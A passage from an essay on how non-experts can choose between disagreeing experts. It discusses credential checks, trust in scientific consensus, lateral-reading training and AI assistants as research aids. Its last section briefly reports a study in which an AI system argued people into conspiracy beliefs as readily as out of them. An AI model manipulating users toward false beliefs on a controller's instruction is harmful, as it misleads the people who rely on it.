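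His argument therefore can't be that novices always fail. It is stronger when limited to the disputes that remain after the easy ones are settled. Suppose novices can settle 70 of every 100 disagreements by checking a licence, a payment or an old prediction. People soon forget those 70, and the other 30 stay in the news for years. Anyone who studied only the 30 would conclude that the tests hardly ever work. As with track records, those 30 are a poor guide to a new disagreement between two local doctors.

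The comparison with trespassing is also weaker for some tasks than others. Noticing that an expert has contradicted himself takes a much smaller judgement than deciding, as Pauling did, whether vitamin C cures colds, and Ballantyne remarks that it may not require any trespassing. Trubody gives the example of the geologist Andrew Snelling, who wrote about a uranium deposit in a scientific volume that takes for granted that some rocks are 2,500 million years old. Snelling also co-wrote an article for a creationist magazine arguing that limestone caves resulted from Noah's flood. A reader who knows no geology can see that these two accounts of the earth's age can't both be right. Ballantyne also distinguishes looking into a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and a novice who moves from even odds to 2 to 1 is closer to looking into it.

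### Trusting science first

Grundmann doubts most of Goldman's tests too, but he thinks laypeople can often identify the better expert in two steps. They should first treat members of the scientific community as experts, because science that works properly selects people for training and talent, makes them compete and rewards rigour. They should then accept the view that most of those experts share. If they learn that a field has broken its own standards, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko by excluding dissenters, they should stop trusting its members.

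He tests this on a German dispute about nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. The German Society for Pneumology had reviewed about 400 papers and concluded that these gases harm old and sick people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, and 113 co-signatories replied that if this were true, smokers, who inhale far more of the gases, would die within months. In January 2019 he debated the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann on television. Both were professors, but Köhler was quick and clear, while Wichmann awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Viewers who looked them up on Wikipedia could have learned that Wichmann researched nitrogen oxides and Köhler did not, and that the great majority of experts agreed with Wichmann.

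This method works well when one expert is an outsider and the insiders agree. It doesn't help the patient, whose two doctors both belong to the relevant profession and have no clear consensus to appeal to. Levy could also say that the viewers already had to trust science and Wikipedia before they started. Grundmann replies in effect that laypeople know how science selects its members, which gives them a reason to trust it that goes beyond habit. That reply won't persuade somebody who thinks the selection is rigged.

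Recognising an expert is also only part of the task. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that a person can be an expert in a subject without being an authority on a particular question, because authority depends on how well founded their belief about that question is. The paper assumes that believing someone on their authority means setting aside one's own reasons. This makes authority harder to identify than expertise, since the layperson has to use evidence to choose the person and then stop using it. But the paper also points out that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority, as the patient does by treating each doctor's advice as evidence with a likelihood ratio. The patient can also get help from the experts by asking the surgeon which of her claims rest on cases like this one and which rest on her general training.

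*Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) argues that laypeople should suspend judgement whenever a field is split on a question of fact, because only experts can break a tie between experts. His example is the advice on COVID vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. A British committee of vaccine experts advised against them because of uncertainty about their safety, while the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Watson doubts that laypeople could have broken the tie even if the American body had been humble, honest and transparent and the British one the reverse.

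That seems too strong. A body that hides its reasoning is more likely to be hiding a mistake, so its opinion deserves a somewhat lower ratio, even if the difference is too small to settle anything. Watson makes a more useful point about the British government, which approved the vaccine for this age group a few days later. The committee had weighed medical risks, while the government also considered lost schooling and mental health. A parent could learn from their public statements, without knowing any immunology, that the two had answered different questions.

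### Changing what people trust

Levy would rather improve the sources people rely on than teach them to choose between experts. He compares the problem with trade in growing cities, where buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation. Governments passed laws and traders set up associations and exchanges, which made it safer to buy from strangers. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims.

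The people who decide which sources are reliable may be novices about most of what they judge. An inspector can test milk for added water, but no similar test exists for a disputed theory. Levy also warns that such a system could give governments or companies power that they would be tempted to abuse. Endorsement can also reduce confidence. Watson describes research in which British consumers judged the safety of a genetically modified food fairly reasonably, then became much less confident when they heard that the government was satisfied with it. Like Tom, they treated an endorsement from a source they distrusted as a reason for doubt.

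### Whether teaching helps

Levy doubts that many people can learn to apply the tests better than they already do. Research on lateral reading gives some reason to disagree. Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page to check what other sources say about its author. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, a large professional body, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small breakaway group. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

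The fact-checkers were not doctors, but they did better because they quickly left both sites and searched for information about the organisations, while many of the others studied the pages themselves. So at least one version of Goldman's problem requires a skill unrelated to the disputed field.

Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues then tested whether schools can teach this skill. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022) describes a trial with 499 high-school students in one American district. Students in classes that had six 50-minute lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in similar classes without the lessons. The researchers tested the students soon afterwards, so the trial can't show whether they still checked sources a year later.

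Ryan Moore and Jeffrey Hancock (2022) measured the effect of a digital literacy course that taught older adults lateral reading, among other techniques. Participants correctly judged 64 per cent of news headlines as true or false before the course and 85 per cent afterwards. A comparison group went from 55 to 57 per cent. If participants were equally good at judging true and false headlines, the likelihood ratio of their verdicts rose from about 1.8 to 5.7. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so those who took the course may have been keener to learn.

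The best evidence on how long such gains last comes from a broader programme. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The students attended classes on health misinformation over about four months. They became better at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still present four months after the classes ended. By then they were also better at judging political claims, which the course did not cover.

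These trials mostly used questions that fact-checkers had already settled, so they don't show that training would help with a dispute between well-qualified experts. Searching can also mislead people when good sources are scarce. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to search the web before judging recent news articles. Searching made them about 19 per cent more likely to believe the false ones, mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. This supports Levy's view that checking can lead people from one bad source to another. A novice should therefore search for the name of the person or organisation, because searching for a phrase copied from a doubtful article will often bring up other articles that repeat it.

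### Asking an AI assistant to gather the evidence

An AI assistant can do much of the searching. In minutes, it can look for both doctors' licences, payments from device makers, national guidelines and published trials, which might take the patient a weekend. The patient then has to trust the assistant's account of what it found. If it has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of five facts right, and its errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 59 per cent.

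AI assistants make mistakes about sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists rate about 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants. Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31 per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, which may have biased the ratings, and newer versions may do better. A user can check how well an assistant handles sources by opening the links it gives.

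An assistant may also weigh sources differently from a careful person. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave AI systems web pages with conflicting answers to controversial questions. The systems favoured pages that closely matched the question, and were little affected by features that people value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. A campaigner who writes a page around the exact question that novices ask could therefore have more influence than a better-informed expert.

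Even an accurate AI system may not make its user more accurate. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Some consulted one of three AI systems, and the rest used whatever method they normally would. The systems named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People using the systems named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, which was no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The systems were already old when the study appeared, but newer ones still depend on users to mention their symptoms.

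Other research suggests that AI systems can change the minds of the people Brennan worried about. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI system argue against it using evidence specific to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. In a 2026 follow-up, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI system could strengthen such beliefs about as well as it could weaken them, depending on the instructions of whoever controls it.

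AI assistants are the closest thing so far to the arrangements Levy wants, because a developer's choice of sources affects what millions of people read. They also carry the danger he warns about, since a few companies make those choices and may not explain them. Users can add to the problem by choosing the assistant whose answers they like best, which would again extend trust from a bad start.

The patient can rely less on the assistant by asking it for documents instead of a verdict. If it reports that the physician owns a share in the exercise clinic, the patient can look up the clinic in the official register of companies. If the physician's name is there, it doesn't matter how reliable the assistant is. The patient needs to check only the findings that could change the decision, as this one could. Omissions are harder to catch, because they leave the patient no document to check. Asking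 a second assistant, from another developer, to find what the first one missed will catch some of them.
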